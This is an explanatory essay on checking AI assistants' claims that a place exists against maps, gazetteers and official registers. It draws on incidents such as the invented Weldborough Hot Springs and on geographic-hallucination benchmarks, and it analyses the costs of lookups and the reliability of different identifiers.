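# Grounding claims that a place exists in maps, gazetteers and official registers

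## Places that do not exist, and what a registry can settle

AI assistants sometimes recommend places that do not exist. Each recommendation contains an existence claim, meaning that it states or implies that the place exists. One remedy is to link each claim to a record outside the model, such as an entry in a map database or an official register of place names. These records can settle only some questions about a place.

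### Two invented destinations

In July 2025 Tasmania Tours, an Australian tour company's website, posted an article titled "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026" that included Weldborough Hot Springs. Weldborough is a former tin-mining village in the island's northeast, but it has never had hot springs, Saueurs reports in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*. AI produced both the text and the pictures. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, quotes screenshots describing the springs as a "tranquil haven" and a favourite among hikers. The list also included Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, a real attraction in the south of the island, which presumably made the invented one easier to believe.

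Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, started getting questions about the springs in September. She told Ralphs that she was soon taking about five phone calls a day, and that at least two or three people a day came to the hotel looking for the springs. A group of 24 drivers from the Australian mainland made a detour to see them. The only water nearby is the Weld River, where prospectors looking for sapphire and tin wear wetsuits against the cold. Nobody counted the visitors. Ynetnews' *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania* reports hundreds, which is possible at Probert's rate over four months, but it gives no source.

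As the questions kept coming, Probert did some research and traced them to the Tasmania Tours article, according to We Are Explorers, an Australian outdoor magazine. The earliest news report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) dates from 21 January 2026, about six months after the article was published. Scott Hennessy, whose company runs the website, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that "our AI has messed up completely". He had outsourced the marketing to a contractor that used AI. He said he normally reviewed each post, but this one went out while he was overseas. He already knew the software could make mistakes, and OutKick's *AI-Generated Travel Blog Sends Tourists Flocking To Hot Springs That Don't Exist* quotes him on animals he had seen it create, including a three-legged wombat. The company deleted the article.

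The visitors had read a web page, and no chatbot appears in any of these accounts. That makes the case more worrying for assistants, because an assistant that searches the web before answering could have found the article, recommended the springs and given a genuine citation that supported its claim. The problem also extends beyond small companies' marketing. *‘Whata Bod’* (Pacifici, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that a local office of the US National Weather Service used AI to make a base map for a forecast, and the map showed invented towns in Idaho.

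The Peruvian case began with an AI tool. In a September 2025 BBC article on the perils of letting AI plan a trip, a guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, described meeting two tourists bound for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a screenshot full of vivid adjectives. He told the BBC that no such canyon exists. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* quotes him as saying that the name combines two places "that have no relation to the description". The tourists had paid nearly $160 for transport to a rural road, without a guide.

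Retellings differ on what happened next. In Saueurs and Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*, both of which draw on the BBC, the guide overhears the tourists and stops them. The OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, an AI-generated summary, describes tourists "stranded in remote areas". In Ynetnews' version, they climb to 4,000 metres before discovering that the canyon is not there. That altitude probably comes from a warning Gongora Meza gave the BBC, quoted at length by Futurism, about what *can* happen to people who follow such advice. The BBC's version, in which the guide stopped them in time, is the one to follow.

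Even that version has a single witness. The travel blogger fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, asked the BBC's journalist about it, and she confirmed that the story rested only on the guide's own experience and expertise. fialka suspects the story was clever publicity, since the guide runs a trekking company, but has no evidence of that either. Weldborough is much better documented, with screenshots, a hotel owner who dealt with the visitors and a company owner who admitted the mistake.

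### Terms

A sentence can claim that a place exists without saying so directly. For example, calling the Weldborough hot springs a favourite among hikers implies that Weldborough has hot springs.

A registry is any maintained list of places that people or software can consult, whether a government, a company or volunteers keep it. *Placenames Tasmania*, a page from the state's environment department (NRE Tas), describes Tasmania's official and authoritative register of place names, which also gives the location of features and has a web service that other software can query. A gazetteer is a registry of place names that gives a location and a feature type, such as village, river or spring, for each. The feature type matters because an entry for a village called Weldborough is no evidence of a spring. Registries of businesses and attractions usually list points of interest (POIs), which are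 single destinations such as the Weldborough Hotel.

An identifier is a code that a registry assigns to one entry. The AI Incident Database filed the Weldborough story under the number 1409, which identifies the record even when newspapers use different headlines. Place registries can also number places, which helps distinguish two villages that share a name.

A pointer is anything an answer gives the reader for checking a claim, such as an identifier, a link or a set of coordinates. For the real springs on the list, a good pointer would be a link to the Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service's page *Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs*, which gives a street address (754 Hastings Caves Road), a phone number and prices.

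A pointer resolves if looking it up leads to an entry, but the entry may be for the wrong place. For example, a map in a Peruvian government travel guide to Cusco labels a lake, Laguna Humantay. A hiker who searches for "Humantay" can therefore find an entry, but it doesn't show that a canyon of that name exists.

Grounding means basing an answer on data fetched from an outside source instead of on the model's memory. The term describes only where an answer came from, so a grounded answer can be false. For example, an answer that repeated the Tasmania Tours article would have been grounded in it.

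Geocoding turns a place name or address into coordinates, as when a map application converts 754 Hastings Caves Road into a latitude and longitude. Reverse geocoding goes the other way. It is a poor test of whether a place exists, because any valid pair of coordinates marks some spot on Earth. A point in the forest outside Weldborough might be labelled "Weldborough" whether or not there is a spring there.

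### Five errors that look alike to a traveller

Several kinds of error can send a traveller to a place where there is nothing to see, and a registry lookup catches only some of them. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' mistakes about geography into fabrication, omission and confusion of attributes. In one test question, a model must pick the point of interest in Beijing from "Silver Spoon Cafe", "Haidian Library" and "None of the other options". Choosing the cafe is fabrication, since the researchers had a model invent it. Choosing "none" is omission, because the library is real. Counting both mistakes is useful to builders because a system that refuses to name any place it cannot confirm will fabricate less but omit more. The scheme has no category for places that have closed, which travellers also need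 to know about.

**The place never existed.** Weldborough Hot Springs is such a case. A lookup should return nothing, and how much that proves depends on whether the registry would have listed the place if it were real. Under the Tasmanian Parliament's *Place Names Act 2020*, the official register covers natural and artificial geographical features, so a named spring is eligible, but it excludes buildings. A missing entry is therefore some evidence against a spring and practically none against a cafe. The Act also permits colloquial names used in good faith, and a well-known local swimming hole may never have had an approved name.

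Gazetteers and maps omit real places often enough to matter. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026), in *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, took place names from 13,746 descriptions of where botanists had collected plants in New Zealand. They used an automated process to check the names against the national gazetteer, then the worldwide gazetteer GeoNames, then the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, and 520 candidate names matched nothing in any of the three. One is "Cabstand", which a government walking guide uses for a road junction on Banks Peninsula. Many such names are historical or informal, so the figure is weak evidence about how often commercial attractions are missing, but it does show that a missing entry does not prove that a place does not exist.

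How often a failed lookup concerns a real place depends on the registry's coverage. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 places, of which 900 are real, and the registry lists none of the 100 invented ones. If the registry lists 95% of the real places, lookups fail for 45 real places and 100 invented ones, so about three failures in ten concern a real place. If it lists only half of the real places, lookups fail for 450 real places and the same 100 invented ones. About four failures in five then concern a real place, so an assistant that answered "no such place" after each failure would usually be wrong.

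**The place has closed.** ZME Science reports that an AI tool sent a family to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains, where the trail had been shut for 18 months. Checking a name register will not reveal this. Tasmania's register covers every place that "has, or had" an approved name, and the law does not require entries to record whether people can currently get in. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service posts closures on a separate alerts page. Closure can also be partial. Pulse Tasmania's *Hastings Caves popular thermal pool forced shut* reports that an equipment failure closed the pool for an expected one to two weeks while the cave tours continued, so visitors temporarily could not bathe even at the real hot springs on the Tasmania Tours list.

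The same problem is worse for events. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that thousands of people travelled to the village of Jurilovca after ChatGPT and other systems confirmed a festival that nobody had organised that year. Because the village is real, only a dated source about the festival, not a place lookup, could have revealed the error.

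**The place is elsewhere.** ZME Science reports that Layla, a travel-planning app, once told users there was an Eiffel Tower in Beijing. A lookup can catch this error if the software compares the entry's location with the claimed one. Checking only that a registry lists an Eiffel Tower would miss it.

**The place exists but is not as described.** The Tasmania Tours list also offered Liawenee, a town where the temperature has fallen to −14.2°C, as a hot springs experience. The feature type may help here, since an entry for a town gives a checker reason to doubt a claim about a spring. It helps less when the description is wrong in a smaller detail. Corry (2026), in *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions*, mentions a mock Greek amphitheatre in Italy that charged visitors $46. Marcus (2026), in *What's behind the rise of the fake tourist attraction?*, opens with what is apparently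 the same site, with sculpted columns and a handful of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor. The site does exist, and a lookup would have found its listing and reviews without checking the age of the columns.

**Two places have been merged into one.** According to the guide, this is how the Sacred Canyon of Humantay came about. A search for the full name should fail, but a search that drops unmatched words can return the lake, which looks like confirmation. Weldborough Hot Springs carries a similar risk because Weldborough is a real village. A merger can also mix up the facts about two real places while leaving their names intact, so both would pass a lookup. ZME Science reports that when a traveller asked an AI tool about swimming in San Sebastián, Spain, the answer included a warning about shark attacks because the tool had confused the beach with the city's aquarium.

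A registry with good coverage can give strong evidence against an invented or merged place, and it can expose a misplaced one if the software compares locations. It shows that a place has closed only if someone has updated the record. Detecting most false descriptions requires a different source, such as the operator's page or a recent visitor's account.

An assistant should first decide whether its answer claims that a place exists and whether that claim needs a lookup. If so, it should choose a registry that would list that kind of place and match the whole name to an entry. It should then check the entry's type, location and current status, and consider whether somebody deliberately added it as a fake. Finally, it should attach a reference that supports the sentence the user will read.

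## How often models are wrong about places without a lookup

A lookup takes time and money, so whether a claim needs one depends partly on how often models get places wrong from memory. The error rate varies widely with the question. Current models almost always fail when asked for the exact position of a shop in a small American city. Slightly older models do much better when planning trips to large Chinese cities, where about one in 25 of the attractions they suggest is missing from the researchers' database. Neither result measures how often models invent places.

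### Street-level questions in one Indiana city

Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LimoBench*, put 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, to models with and without map tools. They drew every place from one saved copy of OpenStreetMap, which covers 35.7 square kilometres and 494 points of interest there. Seventy of the questions name their places plainly, with ten for each of seven operations:

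- geocoding, such as giving the coordinates of a gym called Universal Fitness
- reverse geocoding of a pair of coordinates
- the compass direction from one place to another
- the travel distance between two places
- range search, such as listing the pharmacies inside a rectangle
- nearest-neighbour search, such as listing the five supermarkets closest to a school
- spatial joins, such as listing every car repair shop and pub within 200 metres of each other

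The other 12 questions use nicknames or descriptions, so the model must first work out that "PMU", for example, means the Purdue student union.

A geocoding answer is marked correct only if it falls within 50 metres of the map's coordinates, a route distance must be within 1%, and a reverse-geocoding answer must identify the right place or address. Answers that list several places earn partial credit for overlap with the correct set.

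Without tools, models from several providers averaged between 0.5% and 12.0% on the 70 plain questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 9.4%, and GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model used as the reference, scored 3.1%. Nearly all of Luna's score came from questions about compass directions. It got 20% of those right, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing at random among eight directions.

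Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the average answer took 28 seconds instead of six and cost almost four times as much. This would be expected if the problem is missing facts, since a model can't deduce the coordinates of a gym.

These scores are weak evidence of how often models invent places, though. A model that puts a real gym 300 metres from its actual location fails the geocoding question, but would still be right that the gym exists. Reverse geocoding is a closer test because the model has to produce a name. Scores there were near zero, but they don't separate names of real places elsewhere in town from names of places that don't exist.

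Luna's score rose from 3.1% to 99.3% when it used Limo, a set of 12 map tools that the same researchers built on a spatial database, a geocoder and a routing engine. Other providers' models scored between 92.2% and 100% with Limo. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had the lowest score, 73.6%, and averaged more than one failed tool call for every two questions.

The tools added little to the price or the response time. Luna's average price per question rose from $0.00019 to $0.00042, and its average time from 6.18 to 6.36 seconds. Token use (tokens are the units of text that providers bill for) went up 7.7 times, because every turn of the model now included descriptions of the tools and their results so far. The price rose less than token use because most of the extra tokens were input, which is cheaper than output. The tools ran on the researchers' own computer, so these prices include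 no fee for a map service, and a copy of one city's map is far cheaper to host than a copy of the world's.

Limo's design makes mistaken existence claims easier to catch. Each tool does a single job, and the search tools accept only coordinates or a place that the model has already matched to an entry, not a bare name. Suppose a user asks for pharmacies near Weldborough Hot Springs. A tool that geocoded the name internally might match it to the village of Weldborough and return a sensible list of pharmacies, and nothing in the result would reveal the substitution. With Limo, the model has to geocode the name first, which returns either a failure or the name of the matched entry, and the model can stop there. It can still accept the village by mistake, but the mistake is visible.

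Choudhary and colleagues also ran Luna with two existing open-source toolsets, which reached 50.8% and 75.8%. Both did well on geocoding and reverse geocoding but lost most of their points on operations they had no dedicated tool for, such as routing or spatial joins. Someone who only wants to check whether places exist probably doesn't need Limo in particular.

Even with tools, Luna sometimes misidentified the place a question meant. On the 12 questions with nicknames and descriptions, it scored 95.8% at low reasoning effort. Across all effort levels it made three mistakes in 108 attempts, two of them by choosing the wrong Starbucks when the question described one next to a Chipotle.

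LimoBench's main limit is that its correct answers come from the same copy of OpenStreetMap that the tools read. If the map puts a cafe on the wrong corner, or still lists one that closed last year, a model that repeats the error is marked correct. The 99.3% therefore measures agreement with the map, not accuracy on the ground. The researchers also kept only questions that have an answer in the map, so they didn't test what the models do when a user asks about a place that doesn't exist. With ten questions per operation in one city, differences of a few points between models mean little.

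### Telling real places from invented ones

GeoHaluBench, the 2025 benchmark from Wang and colleagues that includes the "Silver Spoon Cafe" question, tested models on invented places. Those models are well out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but later tests can repeat the problems in the benchmark's design.

The benchmark has 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city. They cover entities (such as whether a point of interest or a road exists), relations between entities (such as whether two roads cross), and attributes (such as a restaurant's category). The five types of error are fabricating an entity, omitting an entity, fabricating a relation, omitting a relation, and confusing an attribute. Each wrong option corresponds to one type, so a wrong answer shows which error the model made.

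The researchers instructed Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, to make up plausible place names, then removed any that appeared in their own database, which combines OpenStreetMap with open data from Foursquare, a company that catalogues businesses. Some of the "invented" options may still be real, because a real cafe can be missing from both sources. Llama-3.1-405B was also one of the models tested. It scored 36.8% on entity questions about Beijing, below the 41.0% that random guessing achieved, possibly because a model that generates a name also tends to rate that name as likely.

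Overall accuracy for Beijing was poor. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 50.3% across all three kinds of question, compared with 35.5% for random guessing. On the entity questions, which are about existence, ten of the 19 models listed did worse than random guessing. GPT-4o was one of them, at 40.8%. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 44.0%, but I would not conclude from this that it knew Beijing better than GPT-4o.

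​The format probably rewards some habits of answering regardless of knowledge.

Scores also varied by city, though not as neatly as one might expect. These are the results on entity questions for four of the models:

| | Beijing | New York | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.7% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.3% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 51.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 40.3% | 34.5% |
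| Random guessing | 41.0% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about less represented regions, for which they chose Cairo, Kabul and Sucre in Bolivia. Their figures partly support this. Across all question types, each of the seven models did worse in those three cities than in New York, but the three cities were not consistently harder than Beijing or London. On entity questions, five of the seven models did better in Kabul than in Beijing, possibly because the databases list mainly the better-known places in Kabul, which would make the questions easier. The four-city trial in LimoBench suggests more clearly that obscurity matters, with generally larger errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, but it used only ten questions per operation and model. It is still sensible to take as a working assumption that obscure places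 are riskier, though the evidence that a whole city's fame predicts the risk is weaker.

Relative to what the researchers expected, omission was more common than fabrication, and they attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge. The Llama models, especially the smaller ones, leaned towards fabrication instead. The overall tendency towards omission may not carry over to assistants. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can pick "None of the other options" in a multiple-choice test, but when a user asks for the names of five hot springs in Tasmania, it has to either report that it lacks them or make some up.

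Another version of the test added a "Cannot Determine" option. Models differed widely in how often they used it, and those that used it often fell in the rankings because declining to answer earned no marks. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 38.8% to 18.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 35%. For an assistant with access to a map, the scoring should reward "Cannot Determine", since that is the ideal moment to run a lookup. But the result suggests that a model's expressions of doubt are a poor trigger for lookups, because two models of similar size and accuracy on the original test behaved so differently.

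Further training on true and false statements about places raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score on this version from 35.1% to 48.6%, but the model was still wrong or undecided about half the time.

### Invented attractions in travel plans

Travel-planning benchmarks are closer to what assistants do because the model writes an itinerary. Software checks the places in it. Three benchmarks report what looks like a rate of invented places, but each counts something different.

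*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,150 requests for trips between ten Chinese cities. Its fictitious attraction rate is the share of recommended attractions that fail verification against the benchmark's database. The paper defines these attractions as "unreal or unverifiable", so despite its name the rate may include real places that are missing from the database. The prompts stated that the model had a complete database of the city's points of interest but did not supply one, so the models named attractions from memory.

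Without tools, the rate ranged from about 2.3% to 9.5%. When the models wrote the plan in one go, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 2.9% and GPT-5-chat 4.5%. Elaborate prompting made little difference for GPT-5-chat, which stayed between 3.9% and 4.6%, but GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 3.9% to 9.5% when it had to work in several rounds and criticise its own draft. The researchers also tested an agent with tools on 250 requests, and its rate was zero. Its tools probably read the same database that was used to score it. If so, the zero rate shows that the agent copied names correctly.

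Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TripTailor*, report the share of plans that stay "within sandbox", meaning that everything in the plan matches their closed database of 40 Chinese cities. Here the models were given information about places in advance and had to choose from it. GPT-4o's plans passed 96.6% of the time, DeepSeek-V3's 93.3% and o1-mini's 78.0%, and the researchers' own step-by-step procedure reached 97.3%. They treat every failure as a hallucination, but they found that o1-mini's most common problem was confusion, such as mixing up transport arrangements or listing a restaurant as an attraction, and that it only occasionally fabricated something outright.

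*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an "out-of-pool" rate for trips to Philadelphia, the share of plans with at least one place from outside the supplied data. It ranged from 6% for OpenAI's o1 to 52% for Mistral Large. The paper's explanation is that models may offer places they remember from training, and many of those will be real. Oddly, o1's rate rose from 12% to 30% when the researchers shortened the list to places that matched the user's preferences. The model may have run short of suitable entries and used restaurants it remembered instead, though the paper doesn't establish this.

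| Benchmark | Places in the database | Unit counted | Share outside the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelEval | 3,411 attractions, 10 cities | Each attraction | 2.3–9.5% without tools |
| TripTailor | 5,622 attractions, 89,224 hotels and 422,120 restaurants, 40 cities | Each plan | 2.7–22.0% |
| ItinBench | 322 attractions, 105 hotels and 500 restaurants, 1 city | Each plan | 6–52% |

Counting per plan instead of per attraction can by itself account for a large gap in rates. Suppose a three-day plan has four attractions a day, or 12 in total, and each has a 4% chance of being outside the database, independently of the others. Then 39% of such plans will contain at least one attraction that is outside the database. The risk for a user who follows a whole itinerary is closer to this per-plan rate.

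The larger problem is that the researchers deliberately left many real places out of these databases, which they built to make planning tasks easy to score. Shen and colleagues kept only attractions that had an official rating of 4A or higher or appeared in travel plans they had verified, so an unrated neighbourhood museum would count as a hallucination. They also dropped every hotel and restaurant that lacked a price, a category or a rating. Philadelphia has far more than 500 restaurants, so a model that recommended a well-known one from memory could easily be marked wrong.

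The databases also differ so much in size that the label "real" or "fictitious" is almost arbitrary. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares travel benchmarks whose databases hold from 1,800 to 85,600 places. TravelEval has about 340 attractions per city and TripTailor about 140, so a small temple could be labelled real in one and fictitious in the other.

A small gap in the database's coverage can make the measured rate several times the true rate. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 attractions and 40 of them are not in the database. If the database lacks 3% of the real attractions that the model tends to recommend, then about 30 of the 40 are real and about ten are invented. The fictitious attraction rate would be 4%, but the true rate of invention would be 1%. The published rates are therefore better read as rough upper limits, and only if the matching software never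 accepts an invented name because it resembles a real one. Checking a sample of the unmatched names by hand, or against a second registry, would correct much of the error caused by missing entries.

### Which claims need a lookup

A lookup is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. The harm depends on how likely the place is to be missing, how likely the user is to go there without checking, and how much a wasted or dangerous trip would cost. On the other side are the price of the query and the damage from false alarms, when the registry lacks a real place and the assistant withholds a good recommendation. In symbols, look the place up if

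p × a × d × L > c + (1 − p) × m × V

where

- p is the chance that the place doesn't exist, before any lookup
- a is the chance that the user sets out without checking
- d is the chance that the lookup exposes an invented place
- L is the loss from a wasted trip
- c is the price of the lookup
- m is the chance that the lookup misses a real place
- V is the loss when the assistant withholds a real place

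Suppose a model recommends a little-known canyon, with p at 3%, a at 5%, d at 80% and L at $160. L is roughly what the two tourists in Peru paid for transport, and the other numbers here are assumptions for illustration. The lookup prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.8 × $160, or about 19 cents. If the query costs 2 cents, the registry misses 10% of real places and each wrongly withheld recommendation costs the user 50 cents, the lookup's average cost is 2 + 4.9, or about 7 cents. The lookup is therefore worth it, and would be for any p above about 1.1%.

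False alarms cost more than twice as much as the query in this example. What the assistant does after a failed lookup therefore matters more than the price. If it keeps the recommendation and says that it couldn't confirm the place, V shrinks and the case for looking up gets stronger. (How likely the place is to exist once a lookup has found nothing is a separate calculation.)

Danger changes the result more than anything else. If one in 1,000 people who go looking for the canyon comes to serious harm, and that harm is valued at $1 million, L rises by $1,000 and the lookup pays for itself even when the chance that the canyon is invented is only about 0.15%. In practice, that means checking nearly every remote or high-altitude destination, including ones the model almost certainly has right.

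For a world-famous landmark, a lookup can cost more than it saves. If the chance that the model has invented the landmark is one in 100,000, and the loss is still the original $160, the lookup prevents an average loss of $0.00006. That is less than the $0.00023 that Limo's tools added to the cost of a question in LimoBench, even without a map fee.

Nearby cafes fall in between. With a $5 loss, a 20% chance that the user goes without checking, and the same 3% and 80%, a lookup saves 2.4 cents on average. Allowing for false alarms, the break-even price is about 2 cents a query. A locally hosted map costs a small fraction of a cent per query, so it is easily worth using. A paid service such as Google's map grounding is worth using only if it costs less than about 2 cents.

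These figures support looking up every named place that an answer invites someone to visit, phone or pay, except for countries, large cities and landmarks on a fixed list of famous ones. The software should apply that list itself rather than ask the model how sure it is, because the models in GeoHaluBench used "Cannot Determine" so unevenly. For most claims, a locally hosted registry is a sufficient first check. A paid query makes sense when the local one finds nothing, or when the trip is expensive, remote or urgent, such as a visit to a clinic. The exemption covers only existence, so an assistant that says a famous museum is open on Monday still needs a current source for the opening hours.

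## Choosing a registry and a kind of identifier

To check a claim that a place exists, an assistant needs a registry likely to list the place and a pointer to the right entry. Five kinds of pointer are in common use: coordinates, numbers from a national gazetteer, identifiers from open worldwide databases, a commercial map company's place IDs, and entries in official registers of addresses, licensed premises or health facilities. They differ in coverage, lifespan and terms of use, but for an AI system it is most useful to know what happens when the model makes up a value. Some made-up values fail when software looks them up, while others lead to a real place somewhere else.

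### Codes from memory

Models recall codes badly, because a code usually has nothing to do with the thing it identifies. In Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, Albert Einstein is Q937 and the film *The Truman Show* is Q214801. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, had GPT-4o turn questions into database queries, which requires the Wikidata code of every person, place or thing in the question. Working from memory after 25 examples, it got every code right in 7% of queries. When software first searched for likely codes and put them in the prompt, it did so in 82%.

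A newer model than GPT-4o has the same weakness with medical articles. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references on orthopaedic topics, of which 37% had the wrong PMID, the serial number that the PubMed index gives each article. The PMID was wrong more often than any other part of the reference, and only 7% had the wrong year. About 7% of the references were to invented articles, so most of the wrong PMIDs were attached to real ones. If the same happens with places, a wrong code is poor evidence that the place is invented.

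A working code is also poor evidence that the thing is real. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews and found that 35 of the 176 references were fabricated. GPT-4o gave 33 of the fabricated references a DOI, a code that should lead to the article's web page. Of those 33 DOIs, 21 (64%) led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so software that checked only whether each DOI resolved would have accepted them.

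### The odds that an invented value resolves

Any latitude between −90 and 90 combined with any longitude between −180 and 180 marks a spot on Earth, so an invented pair within those ranges passes as valid. Even latitude 0, longitude 0 is valid; it is a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. Software can reject 0, 0 because it is a well-known placeholder, but it can't reject an invented point on a Tasmanian hillside on those grounds.

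Small errors in coordinates also go unnoticed. If a model drops the minus sign from Weldborough's latitude, the point moves from Tasmania to the Pacific east of Japan, but the coordinates are still valid.

Extra digits make an invented point look better without making it more accurate. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, which is the distance around the Earth through the poles (about 40,000 km) divided by 360. Each decimal place divides that by ten:

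| Decimal places | Size of one step in latitude |
|---|---|
| 0 | 111 km |
| 1 | 11 km |
| 2 | 1.1 km |
| 3 | 111 m |
| 4 | 11 m |
| 5 | 1.1 m |
| 6 | 11 cm |

A degree of longitude is about as long as a degree of latitude at the equator but shrinks towards the poles, to about 84 km at Weldborough. Rounding a latitude to three decimal places can move a point by up to 56 metres, enough to fail LimoBench's 50-metre test, so four is a sensible minimum for a cafe. Six decimal places imply that somebody has measured the location to within centimetres.

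Models will give six decimal places if asked. In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly gave six-decimal coordinates for a landmark in Innsbruck, Austria. GPT-4o's typical error was 268 metres, and its answers were widely scattered. Gemini's typical error was 317 metres, but its answers were within about 20 metres of each other, nearly all displaced north by the same distance. Asking Gemini several times and checking for agreement would have made the wrong point look more reliable.

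Sequential registry numbers fail in a different way, because most numbers in the range already belong to something. *Overall summary*, a statistical breakdown of the GeoNames gazetteer, lists 13,371,410 places. In *How long does it take new IDs to propagate into the API?*, Gruber (2020) describes adding an entry numbered 12,148,994, so the numbering probably has few gaps. If the highest number is now 15 million, 89% of the numbers in the range lead to a place. Even if it is 20 million, about two thirds do.

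The US government's gazetteer is the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs. USGS calls its identifier "a random number", but a random number is hard to guess only if the range is much larger than the number of entries. GNIS has a little over one million entries. If its numbers run up to about three million, an invented number in that range will match an entry at least a third of the time. *GNIS file format* allows ten digits, and across that whole range the chance would be about one in 10,000. It is safer to assume the higher chance, because a model that has seen many GNIS numbers in training will probably write one of the usual length.

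The Overture Maps Foundation, a group of companies that publishes free map data, instead gives each feature a random 128-bit code through its Global Entity Reference System (GERS). Overture Maps' *What is GERS?* says the code contains no information about location or type. According to Overture Maps' *Using the GERS "system"* (2025), the codes follow the standard UUID version 4 format. That format fixes six of the 128 bits, leaving 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possible codes. Overture has about 88 million places, so the chance that a random code in this format belongs to one of them is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁸.

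| Invented value | Chance that it leads somewhere |
|---|---|
| Any coordinates in the valid range | 100% |
| GeoNames number up to 15 million | 89% |
| GeoNames number of up to eight digits | 13% |
| GNIS number up to 3 million | At least 33% |
| GNIS number of up to ten digits | About 0.01% |
| GERS code, counting places only | 1 in 6 × 10²⁸ |
| GERS code, counting 3.3 billion registered features | 1 in 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

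Google's place IDs are also long strings, and a random one should nearly always fail, though Google doesn't publish how many are in use. Some are easier to construct because they contain a street address encoded in base64, a common way of writing data as text. One example in Google's *Place IDs*, which begins "EicxMyBN", contains "13 Market St, Wilmington, NC 28401, USA". A model could in principle write a well-formed ID of this kind for a house number that doesn't exist. Google warns that IDs for addresses it has inferred from a range of house numbers may return an error or a different place ID. Software should therefore compare the address that comes back with the one in the answer.

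Many official registers use short serial numbers, which have the same weakness as GeoNames numbers, but some add a check digit. The US National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number for doctors, clinics and hospitals, ends in a digit that software can calculate from the other nine. Checking that digit rejects about 90% of randomly invented numbers before any lookup.

### When the code leads to the wrong entry

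A dense numbering system is still usable if the software reads the entry as well as checking that the number resolves. Suppose a model recommends a hot spring and attaches an invented GeoNames number. GeoNames classes only 350 of its 13.4 million entries as hot springs, so a random number that resolves will match one about once in 38,000 times. For a canyon, with 3,775 entries, the rate is about once in 3,500. Checking the type is much less effective for a village, because about 39% of all entries are populated places. Checking the country too helps, since fewer than 1% of entries are in Peru, for example.

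GERS codes need the same check. They are long and random, so an invented or mistyped code is unlikely to resolve, but a model can still give a real code that belongs to the wrong place. It may have memorised one from Overture's own documentation, where a code beginning "fea28f69" appears repeatedly. That code belongs to a building in northern India and would resolve every time. A model can also copy a real code from the wrong line of a list of search results.

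The simplest remedy is never to let the model write a code. In the method that Sharma and colleagues propose, the model writes the name and a short description of each thing, and software fills in the code of the closest match in a stored list. This takes 0.0016 seconds per code. The share of GPT-4o's queries containing a code from outside the list fell from 81% to 0.01%. The researchers call those codes hallucinated, but some may be real Wikidata codes for something else, because the list held only the codes in the test data. The system can still choose the wrong entry from the list. The full set of codes was right in 79% of queries, slightly less than when the model saw the search results first.

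### Who keeps each registry and what it covers

| Pointer | Who keeps the registry | What it covers | What an entry is evidence of | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Nobody | Every point on Earth | Nothing about a place | Free |
| GNIS number | USGS, with the US Board on Geographic Names | Over 1 million natural features and communities in the US and its dependent areas | A recognised name for a feature, past or present | Public domain |
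| GeoNames number | GeoNames and its users | 13.4 million places worldwide | Somebody recorded a feature there | Free with attribution |
| Wikidata code | Volunteers | People, places, works and much else | An editor created an item | Public domain |
| GERS code | Overture Maps Foundation | 88 million places, plus buildings, roads and administrative areas | At least one supplier had a record | Free, under licences that vary by source |
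| Google place ID | Google | Businesses, landmarks, parks, intersections and addresses | Google has or had a record | Searches cost money, but users may store the ID |
| Official register entry | A government body | One kind of premises in one jurisdiction | An authority allocated an address or granted a registration | Varies |

GNIS has large gaps by design, even though it seems like the natural choice for the United States. According to USGS's *What is the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS)?*, the agency removed hospitals, churches, schools, parks, trails, bridges and airports from it in 2021. Caves are still in the database but hidden from the public, because federal rules forbid releasing the locations of caves on federal land and GNIS doesn't record which land is federal. An assistant that used GNIS to check a cave tour would find nothing, even for the most famous caves in the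 country.

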